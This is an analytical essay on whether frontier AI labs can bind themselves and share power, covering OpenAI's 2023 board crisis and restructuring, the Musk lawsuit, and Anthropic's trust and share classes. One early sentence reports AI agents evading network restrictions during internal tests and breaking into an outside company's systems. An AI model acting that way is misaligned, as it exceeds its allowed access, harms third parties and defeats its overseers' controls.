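# Can frontier AI labs bind themselves? Power-sharing governance, voluntary safety commitments and outside enforcement

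## What would it take for an AI lab to bind itself and share power?

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind are discussed most often, and Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI compete with them. These companies decide for themselves most of what happens to their models. They have also publicly promised to restrain themselves, and a few have set up boards, trusts or foundations to keep power over advanced AI from being concentrated in a few hands. Such promises are easy to make but harder to keep when a rival is about to launch or investors want a return, and their value then depends on whether anything stops the company from dropping them.

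Five kinds of decision matter most:

- whether to train a more capable model;
- whether to use it inside the company, which people in the field call internal deployment;
- whether to release it to customers;
- who gets access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that let anyone who copies them run it;
- who may give instructions to the strongest models, and with what safeguards switched on.

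Public debate tends to focus on the release of a model, which is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). Serious trouble can come earlier, when a rule that covers only releases would not apply. Between May and July 2026, for example, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got around network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and security tests and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.

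### Binding a lab and sharing power are different things

A rule is binding if the people it restrains cannot drop it on their own and someone else can detect and punish violations. Sharing power means dividing decisions among people or bodies that can say no to each other. It's easy to have one without the other, though people often treat them as the same thing.

Suppose a founder owns every share of a lab and signs a contract with an insurer. Under the contract, the lab must pay $2 billion if it trains a model above an agreed size before an outside audit, and the insurer's engineers may inspect the data centres. This binds the founder but shares almost none of the founder's power, because the founder still decides alone what to build, who may use it and for what.

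At another lab, the chief executive might appoint a nine-member committee and announce that no model ships without six votes. The committee can refuse to approve a model, so for the moment it shares power. But it exists only because of a company policy, which the chief executive can rewrite as soon as the committee blocks a release.

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as requiring both properties. In their definition, identifiable people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it while that would still help, and must be held accountable if they fail to do so.

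### Four tests for any arrangement

- **Who can change the rule?** If the company can do it alone, the rule lasts as long as the company wants it to.
- **Who can see a violation?** A rule about training runs means little if only the people doing the training know what they ran.
- **Who can punish it?** This means someone with a penalty to impose and a reason to impose it.
- **What does compliance cost?** A company that keeps a cheap promise has shown very little about how it will treat an expensive one.

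Voluntary commitments do badly on the first three. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes, rates their institutional design the weakest in its sample. Labs revise the commitments unilaterally, choose what to disclose, and don't have to justify their safety decisions before any forum. Several labs have delayed or restricted deployments after their own evaluations, according to the same study. Labs can therefore behave well without a binding rule, but outsiders have no way to make them do so.

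Cost is the hardest of the four to judge in advance. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says the real test comes if public benefit "becomes costly". Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a news outlet, that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Pausing is expensive for a lab with commitments that large, and it does not slow other labs.

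### When does a penalty deter?

The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated law-breaking as an ordinary choice: a person offends when the expected payoff beats the payoff from doing something else. For a company that weighs only expected money, this gives a simple condition. A rule deters when

p × F > G

where p is the chance that someone detects and punishes the violation, F is the penalty, and G is the gain from breaking the rule.

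Suppose a law requires three months of safety testing, and a lab would earn $500 million by skipping it. If the fine is $1 billion and the lab has a 30% chance of paying it, the expected penalty is $300 million, which is too low to deter the lab. Better inspection could raise the chance to 60%, or the legislature could double the fine. Either change would raise the expected penalty to $600 million, which is enough to deter the lab.

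But G changes, so a rule that has worked for years can fail when people most want it to hold. If a rival is about to launch, those same three months might be worth $3 billion, and a $1 billion fine would not deter the lab even if detection were certain. The cost of compliance is therefore one of the tests, because most of what a lab gains by breaking a rule is the cost it avoids by not complying.

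In Becker's fuller model, raising the chance of punishment deters people more than raising the punishment by the same percentage if they like risk, and less if they dislike it. If the founders of frontier labs like risk, which seems a fair guess, then inspectors would deter them more than the simple formula implies.

Penalties are poorly suited to irreversible decisions. Nobody can recall model weights once they have spread, and no fine can collect more than a company is able to pay. Somebody therefore has to be able to stop such decisions before they take effect.

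### How hard is each instrument to undo?

Labs and governments have six main instruments to choose from. This table runs from the easiest for a lab to undo to the hardest.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The company, at any time | Mostly the press and public opinion |
| Company policy | Management or the board | Management or the board |
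| Contract | The parties together; one party alone if it accepts the consequences | The other party, in court |
| Corporate charter | Directors and stockholders, plus any holder of a special veto | Stockholders, in court |
| Agreement with a state official | The company and the official together | The official, in court |
| Statute | A legislature | Regulators, prosecutors or private plaintiffs, depending on the law |

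Google's old motto, "Don't Be Evil", is a good example of a statement. Google featured it in its 2004 investor prospectus, but it had no legal force, according to La Nación. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers testing models for dangerous abilities, is a company policy. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that under the framework an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on release.

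A contract commits a lab to an outside party. Rosenbacke and colleagues favour contracts as an early step but concede that a contract "binds least when it matters most". A lab that would have to stop years of work can withdraw, restructure, or move the work outside the contract's reach.

Charters bind a lab more firmly, but how firmly depends on the amendment clause. Anthropic's charter gives an independent trust the power to elect a majority of the board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

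The clearest example of an agreement with a state official is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, which accompanied the company's restructuring. The agreement ends only if both sides agree in writing, and disputes go to a San Francisco court. It records that a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

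However, some of the agreement's protections are limited. The nonprofit must give the state 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission, which is enough time for an attorney general to prepare a lawsuit but is weaker than a veto. Delaware, where OpenAI's business is incorporated, obtained a similar right to advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit's board also decides whether to give up the special shares that give the nonprofit control.

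A statute is at the bottom of the table because no lab can repeal one, but it may still require little. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reviewed US state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. Congress could also override those state laws with a federal one (preemption). A mild statute may restrain a lab less than a strict contract does, even though the statute is much harder to remove.

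### Public benefit corporations, directors and votes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and so is OpenAI's operating business. In an ordinary company, directors must inform themselves before they decide and must not put their own interests first, and when someone offers to buy the company, the price can determine whether they must accept. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum.

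Directors of a public benefit corporation have more discretion. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires them to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. In 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that such companies need not seek the highest reasonable price when up for sale, according to CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*

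So the form lets directors put the mission ahead of profit. Does it make them do so? Hardly. Under the Delaware Code a balancing decision passes if the directors were informed and disinterested and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Very few decisions fail that standard. Directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit. The company must report on its mission to stockholders at least every two years, but the Code does not require it to publish the report, and CNA notes that no law requires an independent audit. (OpenAI went further and promised California public reports every year.)

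Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. In an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the stock. In a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Investors valued OpenAI, which is still unlisted, at $852 billion in March 2026, so 2% of it came to about $17 billion. At Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November 2026, $2 million worth is enough. Someone harmed by a model might sue on other grounds, but cannot bring this kind of suit without owning enough stock.

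A corporate charter can require more than the statute does. OpenAI's requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, counts 20 concessions that the California and Delaware attorneys general won from the company and calls this one the most important.

Voting rights matter as much as duties, and they need not be proportional to ownership. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation took a 26% stake in the business at the restructuring, but its special shares let it appoint and remove every director. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly direct a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, according to The Standard's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. This protects the founders from market pressure and spreads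 power more widely than control by one person would, but only among seven close colleagues. Holding a legal power also does not guarantee that its use will have a lasting effect. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within days.

### Should anyone want power shared?

One argument for sharing power is that it guards against misuse. A person who wants to use a company or government for private ends normally needs many others to cooperate, and some refuse. A large workforce of AI systems that obeys a single person would remove that check. Even if the people in charge today are decent, their successors would inherit the same control.

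Another argument for sharing power is that it guards against honest mistakes. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that before a rocket launch, the controllers ask every station in turn, and one "no-go" holds the launch without anyone having to win a debate first. A lab has no such protection if its chief executive is wrong about a model's safety and nobody can overrule them. The labs accept part of this argument. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* says that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI, and in July 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each proposed a different kind of outside referee.

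People who prefer concentrated control have serious reasons too. One person can act quickly, for example to shut down a misbehaving system at any hour. One person can also be held to account, whereas committee members can each say that someone else decided. Each extra person with access to model weights or security plans is also another target for theft or blackmail.

Rosenbacke and colleagues take the worry about committees seriously, so they want a named individual to be responsible for every consequential decision, with others able to challenge it and an independent supervisor able to stop it. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a stake in the answer. They would also show sensitive evidence to the supervisor and only a summary to the public. That eases the security problem but doesn't remove it, because a supervisor with enough evidence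 to judge a decision could leak that evidence.

Much of the disagreement about speed depends on what the veto covers. If any one of several people can stop a model but all of them must agree to launch it, the lab can handle emergencies as quickly as it would under a single boss. Launches are slower, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the model is and what rivals do in the meantime. No voting rule can settle that question, but it only concerns whether to share power. Someone who would rather leave the decision with one trusted person, such as a founder, still has good reason to want that person bound, because they could later change their mind or sell the company.

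## What happened when OpenAI's nonprofit board tried to control the company?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, which has no shareholders. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. A charity's directors owe their duties to its purpose. If they neglect that purpose, usually only another director or the state attorney general can sue them, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review.

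Donations could not cover the cost of developing AGI, so in 2019 OpenAI created for-profit subsidiaries beneath the charity, moved employees into one of them and sold stakes to investors. The investors accepted profit caps of up to 100 times their investment. OpenAI advised them to view the money "in the spirit of a donation", and it promised that licences to any AGI would benefit the nonprofit and humanity rather than investors.

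The charity's board controlled all of this. It could hire and fire the chief executive, and it chose new directors itself. Investors could not vote for directors, and the directors had no duty to make money for them. Most directors were independent of the company and held no shares in it. A majority of the board could remove another director in writing, without a meeting or a warning.

### Five days in November 2023

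Three directors left the board earlier in 2023, reducing it from nine members to six by November. This lowered the number of votes needed for a majority from five to four. The four who voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, were OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman.

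On Friday, November 17, the four directors dismissed Altman on a video call, with a few minutes' notice. In a public statement on its website, OpenAI (2023) gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but no examples. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He resigned within hours, as did several senior researchers. Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion that January, had received almost no warning.

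Over the weekend, Microsoft and other investors pushed for Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to resign, then let a deadline pass without doing so. On Sunday, Altman came to the office to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Even Murati, whom the directors had appointed two days earlier, wanted to rehire him. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

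Then Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team and assured all OpenAI employees that it had jobs for them. On Monday 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and apologised for his part in dismissing Altman.

By Wednesday, November 22, Altman was chief executive again. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined the board. As part of the compromise, Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation by an outside law firm. In March 2024 the investigators concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

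### Why the directors lost

The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and no court or shareholder vote overruled them. But they had no way to keep the company running afterwards, because the staff could leave and take most of OpenAI's value with them.

A threat of mass resignation is usually hard to believe because people need their salaries, but Microsoft's offer meant that OpenAI's staff could leave without losing theirs. They could also have continued similar work at Microsoft, which ran the servers on which OpenAI trained its models and held a licence to much of the technology. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts that Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

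Financial incentives pushed in the same direction. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, and when Altman was dismissed they were waiting to sell some of it to the investment firm Thrive Capital. That sale closed in February 2024 and valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, so an employee's existing stake had nearly tripled in value. During the crisis, outside investors were backing away from such deals, and some considered valuing their OpenAI equity at zero.

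The directors also lost the public argument. They made a serious accusation in one sentence and then said little more, while staff were told in an internal memo that the dismissal was not about "malfeasance". Altman had a communications consultant, and his ally Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, was sending a journalist unflattering information about the board.

Bad preparation may explain part of the board's failure. The directors had no permanent successor ready, no understanding with Microsoft and no evidence they were willing to publish. With all three, they might have split the staff, or at least held out longer. But the structure would still have left the nonprofit without its own computers and unable to stop a rival from hiring its researchers.

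### Were they right to fire him?

Toner gave her reasons in May 2024, six months after the dismissal and too late to affect the outcome. She said Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that two executives had described psychological abuse by Altman and supplied screenshots as evidence that he had lied. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that, before the dismissal, Sutskever and others had compiled a dossier of about 70 pages for the board that accused Altman of a pattern of lying, particularly about safety.

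If those accusations are true, the board lacked information it needed to oversee the company, and no voting rule could have fixed that. Directors who meet a few times a year learn about a lab mostly from its chief executive, and they can't enforce a safety process if they don't know whether it exists.

Altman's defenders can point to the investigators' conclusion and to the near-unanimous letter. Shear, whom the board had appointed, denied that the dismissal came from a disagreement. They can also argue that Altman's return served the mission. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued their work in an ordinary company that no charity controlled, and the board would have governed a company without staff. Reinstating Altman at least preserved the nonprofit's legal control.

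That last argument seems strong to me only as a description of the choice on Monday, when the directors had already lost their leverage, and it doesn't show that they were wrong on Friday. The letter is good evidence that employees preferred Altman to this board. But most of them had not seen what the directors had seen, many had money at stake, and Toner said that many feared retaliation if they didn't support him. The investigation might have settled the matter, but according to The New Yorker, nobody released a written report of it.

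### The restructuring of 2025

After Altman's return, OpenAI needed more money than donors or capped-profit investors would supply. In 2024 it planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation and end the nonprofit's oversight. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review that October. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

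In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control, but it did not concede the wider argument. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), it told Bonta that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions". The Delaware Department of Justice credits the change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. They have an obvious interest in taking the credit, and OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit from Elon Musk and public criticism from former employees. Still, unlike the petitioners, the attorneys general could have gone to court to block the deal.

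OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, replacing its capped shares with ordinary ones. By 2026, after OpenAI had raised $122 billion from outside investors, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned 22.5% of the company, down from 26%, and Microsoft owned 23.3%, down from about 27%. The Foundation kept its control because it still holds the special shares that let it choose the company's directors.

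Those shares also carry vetoes. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell itself or its main assets, or to create new shares that can vote on directors. A separate contract gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt releases, an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security decisions. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.

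### How well do the conditions bind OpenAI?

The conditions are fairly hard for OpenAI to change, since it cannot end the California agreement alone. But much of the agreement protects the Foundation's freedom to act, which its directors can choose not to use. The wording on the safety committee is also ambiguous. The committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, but the Foundation promises only to notify the state before any material change to the committee's authority.

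The overlap between the two boards is a bigger weakness. By October 2026 the Foundation needed only two directors, Kolter included, who did not also sit on the company's board. The rest could serve on both, so the people responsible for replacing the company's directors could mostly be those same directors. The agreement's remedy is annual training on their duties to the mission, which the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers provide.

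Outsiders can see somewhat more than they could in 2023. Senior company staff must be available to meet the California Attorney General's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. When OpenAI gives notice of a major change, the office can demand relevant information and hire experts at the Foundation's expense. But the agreement does not give the office the right to test models or inspect data centres. Kolter receives whatever the company's board receives, so if management withheld information from the board, as Toner says Altman did, Kolter would not get it either.

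If OpenAI breaks the agreement, California can sue, but the text sets no fine, so a judge would have to decide what OpenAI must do. The agreement's opening pages praise OpenAI for thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to California's economy, and an attorney general might hesitate to drive those away. But Californians elect their attorney general, and suing a giant AI company could be popular.

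The cost of complying with an order to pause has also risen sharply. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI agreed at the restructuring to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so it can no longer shut off all of OpenAI's computing as easily. But OpenAI must earn enough to pay for the services, and a long pause would make that harder.

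The Foundation itself now faces a trade-off between safety and money that the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 did not. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $192 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation. A safety decision that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the Foundation about $19 billion that it could otherwise spend on its charitable work.

In November 2023, the nonprofit's board tried to impose its values on the business and failed. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen later told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because there is no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. He overlooks the 2023 attempt, but a failed attempt hardly answers his complaint. A case in which the safety committee stopped a valuable release and management complied would answer it better.

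### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued to enforce its original mission. He filed in state court in February 2024 and moved to federal court that August. By then he also ran a competing lab, xAI. He claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning the charity's work into a business, and that Microsoft had helped them.

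Musk asked for about $150 billion in damages and for Altman's removal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The money was to go to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to Musk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*. He also wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit status.

OpenAI replied that his donations had come without conditions, that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that he was trying to hurt a competitor. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit company. Coates estimated that it had created around $200 billion in value for the nonprofit.

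On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They concluded that any harm to him occurred before the cut-off dates for his claims, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. The verdict form required them to stop there, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

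Musk promised to appeal. Because other parts of the case were still open, he first needed the judge to enter a final judgment on the claims he had lost, and he asked for one the next day. As of August 2026 she had not entered it and he had not filed an appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account based on the court's docket. His antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were also unresolved, and a mediator was trying to settle the whole dispute. (xAI did appeal in a separate case about trade secrets, which some headlines blur with this one.)

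An appeal would be difficult because higher courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and the timing of a harm is largely a question of fact. The ruling therefore leaves it unclear whether a donor can hold an AI lab to its founding mission. OpenAI changed in steps, from charity to capped-profit company to public benefit corporation, and the ruling shows that a donor who waits to see where such steps lead may run out of time to sue.

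### Do companies like this always drift back to profit?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time. Their explanation applies even when shareholders care about those commitments. Suppose a bidder offers $10 a share above the market price and plans to raise profits by polluting. Someone with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. She would give up $5,000 to prevent the pollution if her choice decided the matter, but the chance of that is perhaps one in 10,000. Refusing to sell is therefore worth only 50 cents to her, so she sells. Other shareholders reason the same way, and the bidder wins even if nearly all of them wanted a clean company. Boards that foresee this may pollute first to deter a bid.

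Hart and Zingales suggest taking power away from dispersed shareholders, for instance through unequal voting rights or a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI had such a board, and its directors still lost. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they lost because OpenAI had guarded against shareholders, when the real pressure came from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and whom the company cannot replace. Ordinary shareholders who dislike a decision can sell their shares, but OpenAI's engineers and Microsoft could bring the company to a halt.

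The theory fits the events of 2023 well, but so do other explanations, and the chapter acknowledges that its account is speculative. Employees might have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, anger at an unexplained decision or fear of being the only one left behind. Recent hires and early employees presumably held very different amounts of equity, yet almost all of them signed, which suggests that money was not the only reason.

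Foundations have controlled some companies for decades, especially in Europe. Research cited in the chapter finds that these companies are fairly profitable, and suggests that they keep to their missions better when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's management. So drift from the mission isn't inevitable. But OpenAI's overlapping boards lack that separation, and few foundation-owned companies have needed hundreds of billions of dollars from outsiders.

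Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School have nearly the opposite worry. In a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, they object that OpenAI and Anthropic take investors' money and then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up. The one precedent they find is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's when Unilever owned it, and they conclude that its guardians hurt investors and set back their own mission. A single case from another industry is weak evidence about AI labs. But OpenAI's directors did come close to destroying the organisation they meant to protect, and stronger powers would not have improved their judgment.

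In *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, Gadinis (2026) argues more hopefully that corporate law already regulates AI. He cites Musk's lawsuit as an example, but it gives his argument little support because the case ended over a deadline. The restructuring supports it better. Because OpenAI was legally a charity, two state officials had the authority to review its plans, and the nonprofit kept the control that the company had intended to end. The charity's board had backed down in 2023, when no outside official supported it.

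Companies could also try to change what superstakeholders want. The Harvard chapter suggests paying staff in shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals, or raising money through bonds that the company doesn't have to repay if it keeps to its mission. But safety is hard to measure, and shares that pay out after three years do little to discourage staff from taking risks that might take ten years to appear. Few investors want such bonds, and engineers who doubt the dangers of AI can take a better-paid job at a lab that attaches no such conditions.

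## How much power does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have?

In the days after OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, investors and customers kept asking Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at his company. He told them all that it couldn't, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI, where Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had written most of the charter. Earlier in 2023 they had set up their own safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five people with no financial stake in Anthropic and elects most of the company's board.

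Israel's answer was good news for investors, but it is less comforting for anyone who hopes the trust can restrain Anthropic. The trust might be unable to cause a crisis because it has little power.

### The design of 2023

Anthropic justified the trust with an argument from economics. Customers, employees and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harms it imposes on them, but the general public can't, because it has no contract with the company. The larger the harms to the public, the worse ordinary corporate governance serves it, and Anthropic thought the harms from AI might be larger than any before. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation allowed its directors to consider the public's interests, but they had little incentive to, because only stockholders could elect, remove or sue them.

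Anthropic's solution was a new kind of stockholder, a trust with votes but no interest in profit, which would hold a special class of stock called Class T. The trust is a Delaware "purpose trust", which means its trustees serve a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries, and its purpose matches the company's. Anthropic expected the trustees to leave everyday business alone and concentrate on extreme events. For example, they might make sure that the company's leaders had reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

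The trust gained power in stages. At first it could elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust fills four of them.

The trust's appointees seem to have become a majority of Anthropic's board on April 14, 2026. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) gives that date for the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), attributes three other seats to the trust: those held by Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, and Jay Kreps, a software executive.

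The majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, and by October 7 the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors appointed by the trust and three others, and the chief executive broke ties under the charter at the time. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling one seat, and it is hard to see why they waited so long.

### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center; and Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

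Only Shah, the chair, is still a trustee. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other three trustees as of late October 2026: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty.

Critics object that a body that picks its own members is not accountable to anyone outside it. Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's outside lawyers, compare the trust to the board of a nonprofit hospital, which also picks its own members. They present the one-year terms as a form of accountability, since the other trustees must regularly decide whether to keep each member. But short terms also make it easy to drop a trustee who causes trouble. Before they appoint anyone, the trustees must also consult Anthropic's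 directors and chief executive, who cannot veto a candidate but can argue against one.

Another complaint is that the trustees lack expertise in AI safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's listing prospectus, finds that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The membership supports this view, since Christiano had founded an organisation for AI safety research and none of the four trustees in October had a comparable background. Anthropic's implicit reply is that AI's effects reach well beyond the lab. Its president, Daniela Amodei, praised Bernanke's experience of economic upheaval when the company announced his appointment, and her brother Dario gave national security as the reason for Fontaine's.

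I think the complaint is fair but not decisive. A former central banker will need somebody else to tell him when a model is dangerous, but he has made unpopular decisions under pressure, which may be a rarer qualification than knowing how to evaluate a model.

If the trustees neglect their purpose, Anthropic can enforce the trust in court, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. The public can't, and the published design doesn't give any state official the role that the attorneys general of California and Delaware have at OpenAI. This leaves enforcement of a trust meant to protect people outside the company to Anthropic and its stockholders, many of whom would profit if the trustees did nothing.

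### Five classes of shares

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. The company was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of that day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). The prospectus sets out five classes of common stock, which separate owning the company from controlling it.

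| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, one vote per share, capped at 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
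| T | The trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. The founders win these votes even if every other stockholder votes against them, and Anthropic can't dilute their 50.1% by issuing more stock. Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, as Financial Express explains, so four of the seven decide how to cast the Class F share. A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares, or being removed for cause.

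The founders' financial stake is much smaller than their share of the vote. The prospectus lists a little over 240 million Class A shares for each founder, counting some stock options, or roughly a tenth of the company for all seven together. They have pledged to give away 80% of that, which would leave them with about 2% of Anthropic and still 50.1% of the votes. This weakens their financial reason to put profit first, which is presumably partly the intention, but it also means they would bear little of the loss if they ran the company badly.

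Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into its own charitable fund, the Public Benefit Fund. Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic, but their Class N shares give them no vote on its directors. If either company sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they convert to Class A and the buyer can vote.

### Who would win a fight?

If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei, they could press the four directors they elect to dismiss him, and replace any who refused. They can't dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit points out, and under the prospectus they have no authority over daily management or strategy. Four of the board's seven votes are enough to dismiss him, but if one of the four seats the trustees fill were empty, the board could split three to three and the motion would fail.

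If the motion passed, Amodei would lose his job but probably not his seat on the board, because the trust can remove only the directors it elects. His sister, who was chairing the board when the company listed, would also keep her seat. The staff might then threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. The founders have worked together for years and some of them lead the research, so the trustees might be unable to hold the company together after the vote.

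In Delaware, directors must approve a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it. The founders control the stockholder vote, but to get an amendment through the board they would need the support of at least one of the four directors chosen by the trust, and the trustees could replace a director who was inclined to support it. The trust can therefore block an ordinary amendment, provided that its seats are filled and none of its directors votes for the change.

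The founders did get one large change through. In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the 50.1% vote, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO*. The board also had to agree, and in early October the trust's appointees held half of its filled seats. There is no record of the trustees objecting publicly. They may have thought that founders would protect the mission better than fund managers. But they accepted a second centre of power alongside the trust, and the founders can outvote everyone else on general matters for as long as the arrangement lasts.

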